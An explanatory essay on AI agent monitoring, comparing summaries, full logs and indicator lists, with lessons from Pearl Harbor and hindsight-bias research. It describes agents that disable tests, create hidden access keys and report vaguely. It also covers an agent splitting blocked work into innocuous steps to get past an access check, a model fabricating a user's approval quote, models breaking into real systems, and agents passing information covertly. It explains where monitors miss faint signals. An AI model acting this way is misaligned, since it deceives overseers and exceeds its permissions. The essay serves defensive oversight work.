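# What a monitor of AI agents should remember: selective summaries, full logs and indicator lists

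## Long agent runs, monitors and weak signals

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. It reasons in writing, runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or someone stops it. Agents now write software, move data between systems and maintain servers for hours or days at a time, usually without anyone checking each action as it happens. The companies that run them therefore use a monitor, usually another language model, to read what the agent did and flag anything that looks like sabotage, data theft, deception or recklessness. A monitor cannot keep all of a long run in view at every moment, so a rule must determine what it keeps, and that rule limits what the monitor can still notice at the end.

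An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of what it saw, reasoned and did during a task, and a transcript is the written record of that sequence. Engineers measure a transcript's length in tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. In ordinary prose, that would be about 375,000 words, or roughly four novels, although much of a transcript is code, file listings and error messages.

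A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one time. Leading models in 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, so a monitor can often read an entire trajectory at once. Doing this once is affordable, but doing it after every step is far more expensive. If 200 steps average 2,500 tokens each, the trajectory is 500,000 tokens long, but a monitor that rereads everything so far after each step processes 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, or just over 50 million. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, but they still charge for it. Models also overlook more in long transcripts than in short ones, so a monitor can miss things even when the whole trajectory fits in its window.

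### Stored, read and carried forward

People who build these systems use "memory" for several things. It can mean the data left on disk after a run, the text the monitor reads when it gives a verdict, or what the monitor carries forward from one reading to the next, such as a summary, a suspicion score or a list of earlier oddities.

The record a company keeps of a run can easily differ from what its monitor sees. A company may store every token while the monitor reads only the latest twenty steps and a one-paragraph summary of the earlier ones. An investigator could recover step 31 from the disk a month later, but at step 200 the monitor has no information about step 31 unless the summary mentions it. In other cases, the monitor reads every step as it comes and the company deletes the transcript that evening.

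A retention rule determines what a monitor carries forward or stores from a trajectory. Three such rules cover most of the practical choices. Judged-relevance filtering keeps only what the monitor judges important as it reads, usually in a running summary. Full logging stores the complete trajectory, whether or not anyone reads all of it. For the third rule, people write an indicator list in advance, naming observable events they expect to precede a given kind of trouble. The monitor then enters matches and other anomalies in a dated record, called an indications chronology, without waiting for proof that the entries are connected.

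### A data migration in 200 steps

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company asks a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent takes 200 steps and about 500,000 tokens, and the records arrive intact. Four of the steps are slightly odd:

- At step 31 the agent opens a settings file that the migration does not call for.
- At step 78 it switches off a failing test.
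- At step 122 it creates a second access key for the new database, although the first key works.
- At step 187 it writes a progress note saying that it has "tidied up access and config", with no mention of the key or the test.

Each step has an ordinary explanation, and a human engineer might do all four in a normal week. The agent may have opened the file to look for a server address. The test may have been bound to fail because it checked the layout of the old database. People create spare keys so that two scripts can run at the same time, and they also write vague progress notes.

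Read together and in order, the same four steps could also mean that the agent found out how access to the system works, removed a check that might have exposed a change, gave itself a way in that outlasts the task, and left this out of its report. The trajectory doesn't prove this, but someone who sees all four steps has more reason to inspect the second key than someone who sees only one.

Observations like these are weak signals, meaning that each is slight evidence alone but shifts the odds when combined with others. Noise is information that does not bear on the danger in question and makes these signals harder to notice. The other 196 steps contain plenty of noise, including crashed scripts, permission errors and repeated attempts at the same command. Several of these look more alarming at first than anything on the list above.

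### Pearl Harbor

Intelligence services faced this problem long before anyone built a monitor. The best-known study of it is about the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, wrote the study at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, using the congressional hearings, participants' memoirs and interviews. The Pentagon at first classified the work, and for a time she could not read her own research, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

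Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, examined how Japan could surprise the United States, which could read secret Japanese codes and expected war at any moment. More than 300 planes from six aircraft carriers reached Oahu at 7:55 on a Sunday morning and, as U.S. Congress' *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946) records, caught the forces there by surprise. The raid killed 2,403 Americans.

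There were many signs before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages since 1940, in an effort code-named Magic. American Heritage's day-by-day narrative, *Pearl Harbor* (2025), quotes the "deadline" messages, in which Tokyo told its envoys in Washington to secure an agreement by 25 November, then gave them until the 29th and warned that "after that things are automatically going to happen."

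Other intercepts were about the harbour itself. On 24 September Toyoda (1941), the Japanese foreign minister, asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and to report on the warships and carriers there, including those tied up at wharves and buoys. Five days later Kita (1941), the consul general, replied with a set of two-letter codes for the moorings, such as KS for the repair dock and FV for the vicinity of Ford Island. The US Navy translated this reply on 10 October. A footnote to the translation lists the Tokyo message Kita was answering as "not available".

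Some of the signs were periods of radio silence. A witness in U.S. Congress' *The War Warning of November 27th* remembered that Japanese radio traffic had been very heavy until mid-November and then almost ceased. On 2 December Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, whose radio signals nobody had detected for more than two weeks. Intercepts also showed Japanese officials destroying their codes and confidential papers. On the morning of the attack, American forces detected a Japanese submarine, and radar picked up the incoming planes.

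The list looks damning partly because it leaves out almost everything else that was on the same desks. On 18 October Akiyama (1941) reported to Tokyo from Panama that five freighters and two tankers had moved toward the Pacific since the 14th, and described new hangars and underground tanks at an airfield by the canal. Japanese consular staff sent many reports like this, so a question about berths in Honolulu could pass for routine spying. Tokyo's five-part plan of the harbour was more precise than a count of freighters, and an analyst who already suspected a raid might have looked at it more closely, but few people suspected one.

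Reports on the carriers conflicted. On 26 November the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii told Kimmel that a strong concentration of submarines and carrier aircraft was in the Marshall Islands, while a report from the Philippines placed all known Japanese carriers in home waters. By then the striking force had left the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and was steaming east under radio silence.

The most conspicuous evidence pointed to Southeast Asia. Japanese troops and ships were gathering around Indochina, and the Navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. That evidence was sound, and Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii. Noise, in Wohlstetter's sense, need not be false, because accurate reports about one danger can draw attention away from reports about another. Similarly, a monitor that is busy following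 a real bug in the migration script can miss signs of a different problem.

Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had the relevant material, but that too much irrelevant material surrounded it. Robert Zarate quotes her in his introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter, 2009), a collection of papers by her and her husband Albert. She wrote that the signals people later called unequivocal become, in the setting of December 1941, "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack".

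Besides noise, her account describes information scattered among several government agencies, with bureaucracy and secrecy slowing or stopping its movement. Some material was stored and not read in time. The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review of whether the government had treated the two Hawaii commanders too harshly, notes that Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists to decode all the Japanese traffic, and that analysts put diplomatic messages ahead of military ones. Other material was read but not passed on. Washington did not tell Kimmel or General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that Japanese agents had orders to report the exact positions of ships in the harbour, and Kimmel did not tell Short about the missing carriers.

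Scholars still dispute whether noise hid the danger or officials had enough evidence but didn't believe it. The 1995 review partly supported the second view, concluding that the two commanders knew enough to justify more vigilance than they showed.

### Hindsight bias

"After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, but before it the same signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who says in O'Reilly's *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced him, found a way to test this remark. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. It is hard to demonstrate because people may also learn something legitimate from the outcome.

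Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, got round this by giving most of the subjects a false outcome. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that gave an outcome, which was different for each group and true for only one. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

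In all 24 comparisons, the students who had been told of an outcome rated it more probable than the students who had been told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For instance, one group that knew no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while students who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent.

Fischhoff's findings on relevance bear most directly on monitors. He also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact, worded the same for every student, was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students in a Hebrew-speaking group who knew no outcome rated it 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

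Telling people to ignore an outcome they knew did little to reduce its effect on their own estimates or on their guesses about other people's. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. A third experiment asked students who knew the outcome to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

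Later studies have mostly replicated the effect, with some complications. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of an outcome at about 61 per cent under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent under foresight instructions. The results in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* were mixed. Participants' memories of what they had expected shifted toward the outcome they saw, as the theory predicts, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. The bias in memory therefore seems more robust than the sense that the outcome was inevitable.

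Anyone who opens an agent's log after an incident already knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed students did. Suppose a stranger uses the second access key to copy the customer records. Step 122 will then stand out, step 78 will look like preparation, and the monitor that let both pass will look incompetent. That judgement may be fair, but it may also rest on information the monitor did not have. If a company bases its retention rule on such a review, the rule is likely to require the monitor to keep "the important steps", as if it could have recognised them when they happened.

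### How far the likeness goes

A monitor at step 122 is in roughly the same position as a naval analyst on 10 October 1941. It has one item with a mundane explanation, many other items and limited time to read them, and it does not yet know the outcome, which would show which items matter. It may also face concealment, since an agent that meant harm would have reason to make each of its steps look ordinary, much as the Japanese carriers kept radio silence.

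The two cases differ most in how the record was made. The U.S. Congress committee held open hearings on some 70 days, examined 43 witnesses and took about 15,000 pages of testimony to reconstruct what American officials had known, and it had seven earlier inquiries to draw on. Much of the testimony was people recalling, years after the disaster, what they had seen and thought before it, and hindsight distorts such memories. Software can record an agent's every command, file and line of written reasoning as the run proceeds, so no one has to reconstruct the run from memory. This record also has gaps, since a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced what it did.

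Engineers can also replay a run, which nobody could do with the events of November 1941. They can give one trajectory to three monitors with different retention rules and see which ones raise an alarm, or restart the agent from step 121 and see whether it makes a second key again. Replay is seldom exact, because a language model's output is partly random and the systems around it change.

Comparison across runs matters even more, because it can make a fact's relevance measurable. Fischhoff conceded that nobody can say for certain how probable a unique event was, or how much weight each fact before it deserved. But a judge who had already seen four indistinguishable wars of the British–Gurkha kind, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise the estimated probability of a Gurkha victory after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Pearl Harbor happened once, whereas a company may run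 the same sort of migration thousands of times. It can count how often agents create a spare key in runs that turn out clean and in runs that turn out bad, and so measure how much weight step 122 deserves.

The count depends on knowing which runs were bad. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the bombing made the answer clear within two hours. But if an agent creates a spare access key during a migration, the key may sit unused for a year, and the run will be recorded as a success until somebody uses it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting misbehaviour in test runs, so they know from the start which runs are bad. However, like Fischhoff's informed group, they then already know the outcome when they judge how visible the planted steps should have been.

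## Keeping only what the monitor judges relevant

People who build monitors have good reasons to rely on summaries. A summary takes far less work to reread than a transcript, and a person can read it in a minute. Comparing hundreds of summaries can also reveal a pattern that no single transcript contains. Agents often summarize their own histories too. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes many systems that condense their records at intervals or when a task ends, and notes a trade-off between abstraction and long-term recall.

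### The running summary

The simplest version is a running summary. The monitor reads the first stretch of a trajectory and writes a note about it. It then reads the second stretch alongside that note, writes a new note to replace the old one, and continues like this to the end of the run. One of the monitors in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) works through fixed-size excerpts this way, and after each one it also scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been so far. If xₜ is the stretch that the monitor reads at time t, and mₜ is the note it then writes, the procedure is

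mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where f is the summarising model.

The note stays about the same length, so updating it late in a run takes no more tokens than updating it early. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that does this by keeping fine detail only for its current subgoal and collapsing finished subgoals into a general summary. If a monitor updates a 500-token note after each of the migration's 200 steps, and each step is 2,500 tokens long, it reads 200 × (2,500 + 500) = 600,000 tokens and writes another 100,000, compared with about 50 million for full rereading. Short texts may also be easier to judge. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

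The drawback follows from the same formula, because when the monitor reads step 122, all it has from the first 121 steps is the note m₁₂₁. Two migrations could lead to the same note by step 121 even though the agent opened the settings file at step 31 in only one of them. From then on, the monitor could not tell them apart unless the agent opened or mentioned the file again. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for agents, describes a system that rewrites its memory after every 5,000 tokens, and calls this "inherently lossy" because details from earlier sections can fade as new ones come in.

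Even a careful summariser loses a lot over many rewrites. Suppose a line about the settings file has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite. Its chance of surviving the 90 rewrites before the agent creates the second access key at step 122 is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and its chance of reaching the final note is about 18 per cent. Real summarisers drop lines selectively rather than at random. One would probably keep "the agent is moving customer records" to the end but drop the settings file early, because nothing in the next few dozen steps makes it seem relevant.

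### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed a version that avoids most of this rewriting. In October 2024 it released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer, and the company needed to know how customers were using it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes the method Anthropic's safeguards staff had adopted.

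A model first reads a single interaction, which is everything a user sent and everything Claude produced in reply. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens with a fixed structure, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.

The second stage uses only the summaries. A model reads hundreds of them, usually all from one user, and writes a report that breaks down the overall activity by type, analyses the possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in Anthropic's instructions to the summariser. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports to read, and they can open the cited interactions to check a report. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

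This compression lets the monitor consider all of a user's activity together. Three hundred interactions of 200,000 tokens each total 60 million tokens, about sixty times what a leading model can take in at once in 2026. Their summaries, at 400 tokens each, total only 120,000 tokens and fit easily. Each interaction also goes through only two rounds of summarising, whereas the opening steps of the migration would go through nearly 200 in a running summary.

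Companies more commonly use classifiers, models trained to score each interaction for particular kinds of harm. Classifiers are inexpensive to run, and Anthropic kept using them, for instance to stop Claude from creating social media accounts. But scoring each interaction separately reveals little about harm that exists only in the aggregate. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking clicks on their advertisements. A single click isn't enough to tell which. If each click scores close to zero, so does the user's average. A report that lists 300 requests to click on advertisements, however, makes the fraud fairly plain.

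Anthropic has since made a similar argument for keeping customers' data longer. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had caught several attacks through hijacked customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

Classifiers are also trained on harms that someone has already thought of. Anthropic gave its summariser a list of harms too, but told it to flag anything else that was overtly harmful. The summariser flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which were not on the list. Without summaries, staff would have had to find such cases by reading traffic that no classifier had flagged, which Sumers and colleagues considered impractical at that scale and a possible threat to users' privacy.

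Both examples show real advantages over classifiers, but they are easier to catch than the migration. The evidence of a click farm is the main content of every interaction, so even a very short summary will include it. An attempt to buy explosive precursors is unexpected, but it is alarming by itself. The four odd steps in the migration are incidental to the task, and none is alarming by itself. A method could catch every click farm and still omit all four steps, because the model writing a first-stage summary cannot identify minor details that become important only alongside another summary.

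### Checking the summaries

Anthropic's staff tested the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from ordinary use and some from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. Raters judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important) on a four-point scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No". Summaries passed if they were graded "Yes" or "Mostly", the grade for minor deficiencies. The raters found 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98 per cent complete enough.

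These are strong results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The main difficulty would remain even with a better model, because the raters had to decide what was important when they read the interaction. A weak signal looks minor on its own, so a summary that omits one can pass the test and perhaps even deserve full marks. Unlike Fischhoff's informed students, the raters had no known outcome to guide them. A naval officer checking digests of Japanese consular messages in October 1941 could reasonably have approved one that left out Kita's codes for the moorings. To measure such omissions, researchers need to know beforehand which details will matter.

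Sumers and colleagues have a partial answer, because their reviewers could check the summaries against the original interactions. Reviewers first read the report on a user's activity. If it seemed to show a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. From these checks, the team found the reports to be highly reliable indicators of how people were using the system.

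The citations protect well against false accusations, since a reviewer can see at once whether the user did what the report describes. They protect less well against omissions. The random sample could turn up something the summaries had missed, but reviewers drew it only for users whose reports already looked bad. If the summaries leave out the suspicious details, the report looks harmless and the reviewer doesn't draw a sample. The team also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' verdicts, but the reviewers had started from the same reports.

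Random samples are also poor at finding a few faint signs. Suppose a user has 300 interactions, four of which contain one faint sign each, and a reviewer reads ten at random. The reviewer has about a 13 per cent chance of reading at least one of the four, and about a 0.6 per cent chance of reading two or more, which they would need to connect the signs.

All of this depends on keeping the original transcripts. Anthropic's method filters what models and reviewers read, but the full interactions remain in storage, at least for a time. If a company keeps a running summary and deletes the transcripts, reviewers can't sample them or trace citations back to them.

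### How Anthropic uses summaries in 2026

Anthropic now uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor its own agents as well as its customers. Its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a set of monitors that check, after the fact, how agents behave when Anthropic staff use them. One monitor reads both prompts and outputs and flags about 1 per cent of ordinary traffic. A second stage filters out 95 per cent of those flags, so 100,000 pieces of traffic would produce about 1,000 flags, of which 50 would remain. Hierarchical summarisation then brings around 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher's attention. Without this kind of reduction, a small team could not review the flags.

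Anthropic tested the second stage by adding five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and the stage kept four of them. Five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate, and the company acknowledged that it often changes the filters without measuring how many real problems the changed filters remove.

It also reported that monitoring failed twice in actual use, when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage, which judged their relevance, did not pass either incident on to a researcher, probably because it concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic would have liked to see both incidents.

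The same document describes a better kind of random check than the one from 2025. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to test the models that Anthropic uses as monitors during training and as graders in its behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without relying on a model's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular strings of text. This kind of check can find problems in a run that every monitor passed, and the researchers did not see many important misses. But they had the same disadvantage as the raters, because a faint sign of trouble in a randomly chosen transcript looks as innocent to a person as it does to a model.

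Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that monitoring found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions covered. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but the incidents described are mostly visible within a few exchanges, and a scheme spread over hundreds of steps would be much harder for this kind of filter to detect.

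Summaries also don't help with runs that nobody monitors. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations run by an outside firm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

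*Back to Basics* (2026) delays the judgment of relevance until the whole trajectory is available, using extract-and-evaluate, a method Arike and colleagues introduced earlier the same year. One model reads the complete trajectory and picks out the suspicious steps, in order. A second model sees only those steps and gives the final score, so it does not have to search for a subtle attack while also weighing the agent's excuses for it. This is probably the best form of the rule for weak signals, because the first model can reconsider step 31 after reading step 122. However, it loses some of the savings because a model must read the entire run, and the second model still cannot consider a step that the first one left out.

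### What remains of the migration

If a summariser reduces the migration's 500,000 tokens to 400, it has an average of two tokens for each step. It will use most of them to report that the customer records arrived intact, which is the main result, and to describe the crashed scripts and permission errors that took up much of the agent's time.

The summary has a fair chance of including the disabled test at step 78, probably with its excuse, as "switched off an outdated test". Whether it includes the second access key at step 122 depends more on the instructions. The summarising prompt in *MESA* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs the model to include the "KEY turns" of a trajectory, including those that changed the state of things, and to copy commands and identifiers word for word. That would favour keeping the access key. But "KEY turns" also include any turn in which the agent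 ran a command, which for a coding agent is nearly all of them, so the model would still have to choose. A looser prompt might well produce "set up access to the new database", which is true but leaves out that there are two keys.

The settings file at step 31 is the detail most likely to be missing from the summary, because the agent opened it without changing anything. A more structured format might keep it. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) condenses coding runs into four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. The file could appear under the context explored, though probably in a list with dozens of others.

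The vague progress note at step 187 may be the most likely to be kept. It is already a summary, so a model writing the final note can easily reuse the phrase "tidied up access and config". A reviewer would then be reading the agent's own description of steps 78 and 122. If the company had kept the transcript, the reviewer could search it to see what "access" meant and find the second key within minutes, but the note gives little reason to check.

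## Keeping the whole record

A company that stores complete transcripts does not have to decide during a run what will matter later. Investigators can return to step 31 of the migration with a question nobody had in mind when the agent opened the settings file, such as whether the file held a password that has since leaked. They can also give the same transcript to a better monitor a year later. These later checks work with a list of warning signs only if somebody thought of the right sign beforehand, and with a summary only if the summariser happened to keep the right detail. Even a very good summariser can reduce two different migrations to the same note.

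### Storing and reading

Full logging requires a company to store transcripts but not to read them, and storage is much cheaper than reading. If a company has a million runs a year, each as long as the migration (500,000 tokens), a year of transcripts takes up 2 terabytes at about four bytes per token. Storing them costs about $40 a month at two cents per gigabyte, roughly the going rate for cloud storage. Having a model read them all once costs $500,000 if it charges a dollar per million tokens. Screenshots would raise the storage bill a good deal, but reading would still cost far more.

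A company can store everything and decide separately how much to read, when, and with which model. If it reads a tenth of its transcripts and misses the important ones, it can still read the rest because it kept them. Keeping the full record does not make a monitor better at finding faint signs in long transcripts.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some internal systems and inspect the code of the safeguards on them. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor, a version of GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full history of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. It covers more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic, and the remainder comes mainly from custom or local setups. Within 30 minutes of a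 session's end, the monitor reviews it, assigns it a category and severity level, and alerts staff if the case is serious.

In five months, the system read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, set off moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

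One case shows why the monitor needs the whole session. After getting an "access denied" error, an agent tried several ways around it, and at one point split the work into steps small enough that none looked problematic alone. A monitor that judged each step separately would have had little evidence of a problem. OpenAI rewrote the instructions that had encouraged this behavior, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

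The monitor also flagged every incident employees had reported through other channels, and some they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees notice only some kinds of trouble, and the comparison cannot reveal incidents that both they and the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much real misbehaviour the monitor misses.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that monitoring before July covered "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". The company did not explain why this differs from the March figure, and the two may count different things. More importantly, the monitors did not run at all on the cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's agents did the most damage that summer.

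### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This raised the new question of whether Anthropic's own records showed Claude ever reaching the open internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how quickly staff found past incidents by searching stored transcripts. They began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 stored runs, the earliest from April. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had known that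 the test machines were online. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

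Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the search had found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts.

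Summaries written at the time might well have hidden all of this. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, and in much of its reasoning Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A summariser could reasonably have written "attacked the simulated target" and left out the web addresses that Anthropic later searched for.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from chosen points in its stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the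 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward believing it was in a simulation. Researchers could not have run this experiment from a summary, because it requires the exact text the model was given.

Running newer monitors on old records gave mixed results. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

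### OpenAI's second reading

OpenAI learned of its own incident through a security alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal credentials. The next day it connected the alert with an intrusion that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. The stored reasoning became useful afterwards, when the company reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs.

The review traced the behaviour to training. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had occasionally found ways to pass information to one another, and the more serious forms of this had become much more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible. Staff had seen an instance in late May, but establishing that this was a trend required a search across many runs.

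OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hindsight makes this estimate somewhat less reliable. For the review, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, so it had the same advantage as Fischhoff's informed students. If the current monitors share that tuning, their performance on this incident is weak evidence of how well they would detect the next one.

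OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a severe alert comes in, on-call staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How long to keep it

Computer security faced a similar problem in December 2020, when the security firm FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. Customers, including several US federal agencies, had been installing the updates since the spring. Investigators needed logs many months old to learn what the intruders had done, but some agencies had kept far more than others.

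In August 2021 the White House budget office set a common rule for federal agencies on keeping logs. Agencies had to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them immediately, and for another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They had to keep complete copies of network traffic, which are enormous, for only 72 hours. Congress's auditors found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the fullest level of logging.

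The European Union's AI Act sets a lower minimum. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products.

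None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, and those for regulated products start in 2028.

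Even then, the Act will probably not require anyone to keep the full transcript of the database migration. A coding agent does not become high-risk just by handling customer records. Article 12 also requires logging only of events that help people identify risks and follow how the system operates, so someone still has to choose which events to record. EU data protection law, which already applies, forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

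Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. A company that deleted every transcript after six months would have lost the transcript of the incident by the end of July. Under the American schedule, it would still have been in active storage.

### Privacy

The transcript of the migration is likely to contain customers' names and addresses, and perhaps passwords, scattered through commands and error messages. A company that keeps a million such transcripts gives attackers a reason to steal them and its own staff the chance to browse customers' private data.

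The usual reply is to limit who can read what. At OpenAI, the monitor reads every session it covers, but people see only the sessions that appear problematic. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts for an independent investigation. The public gets only the Mythos 5 transcript, with light redactions planned in July to protect the organisations affected. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a finer division in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Sensitive text would go into an encrypted or restricted store, while the everyday log would hold keyed hashes of fixed identifiers. A keyed hash is a code computed from a piece of text with a secret key. Identical texts give the same code, but someone without the key cannot practically work back to the text.

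Applying the same technique to passwords could preserve much of the evidence in the migration. An investigator could establish that a password in the settings file at step 31 was the one used in a later break-in, without seeing the password.

Expiry dates limit the damage from a theft, because a thief can't take transcripts the company has deleted. But they also destroy the evidence of slow harms first. Moving older transcripts to a store that staff can open only for a named investigation seems a better compromise than deleting them at six months, at least for agents with access to important systems.

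### The cost of an investigation

A full record can be expensive to analyse even if it is cheap to store. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is around $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

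Few incidents can get this much attention. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents.

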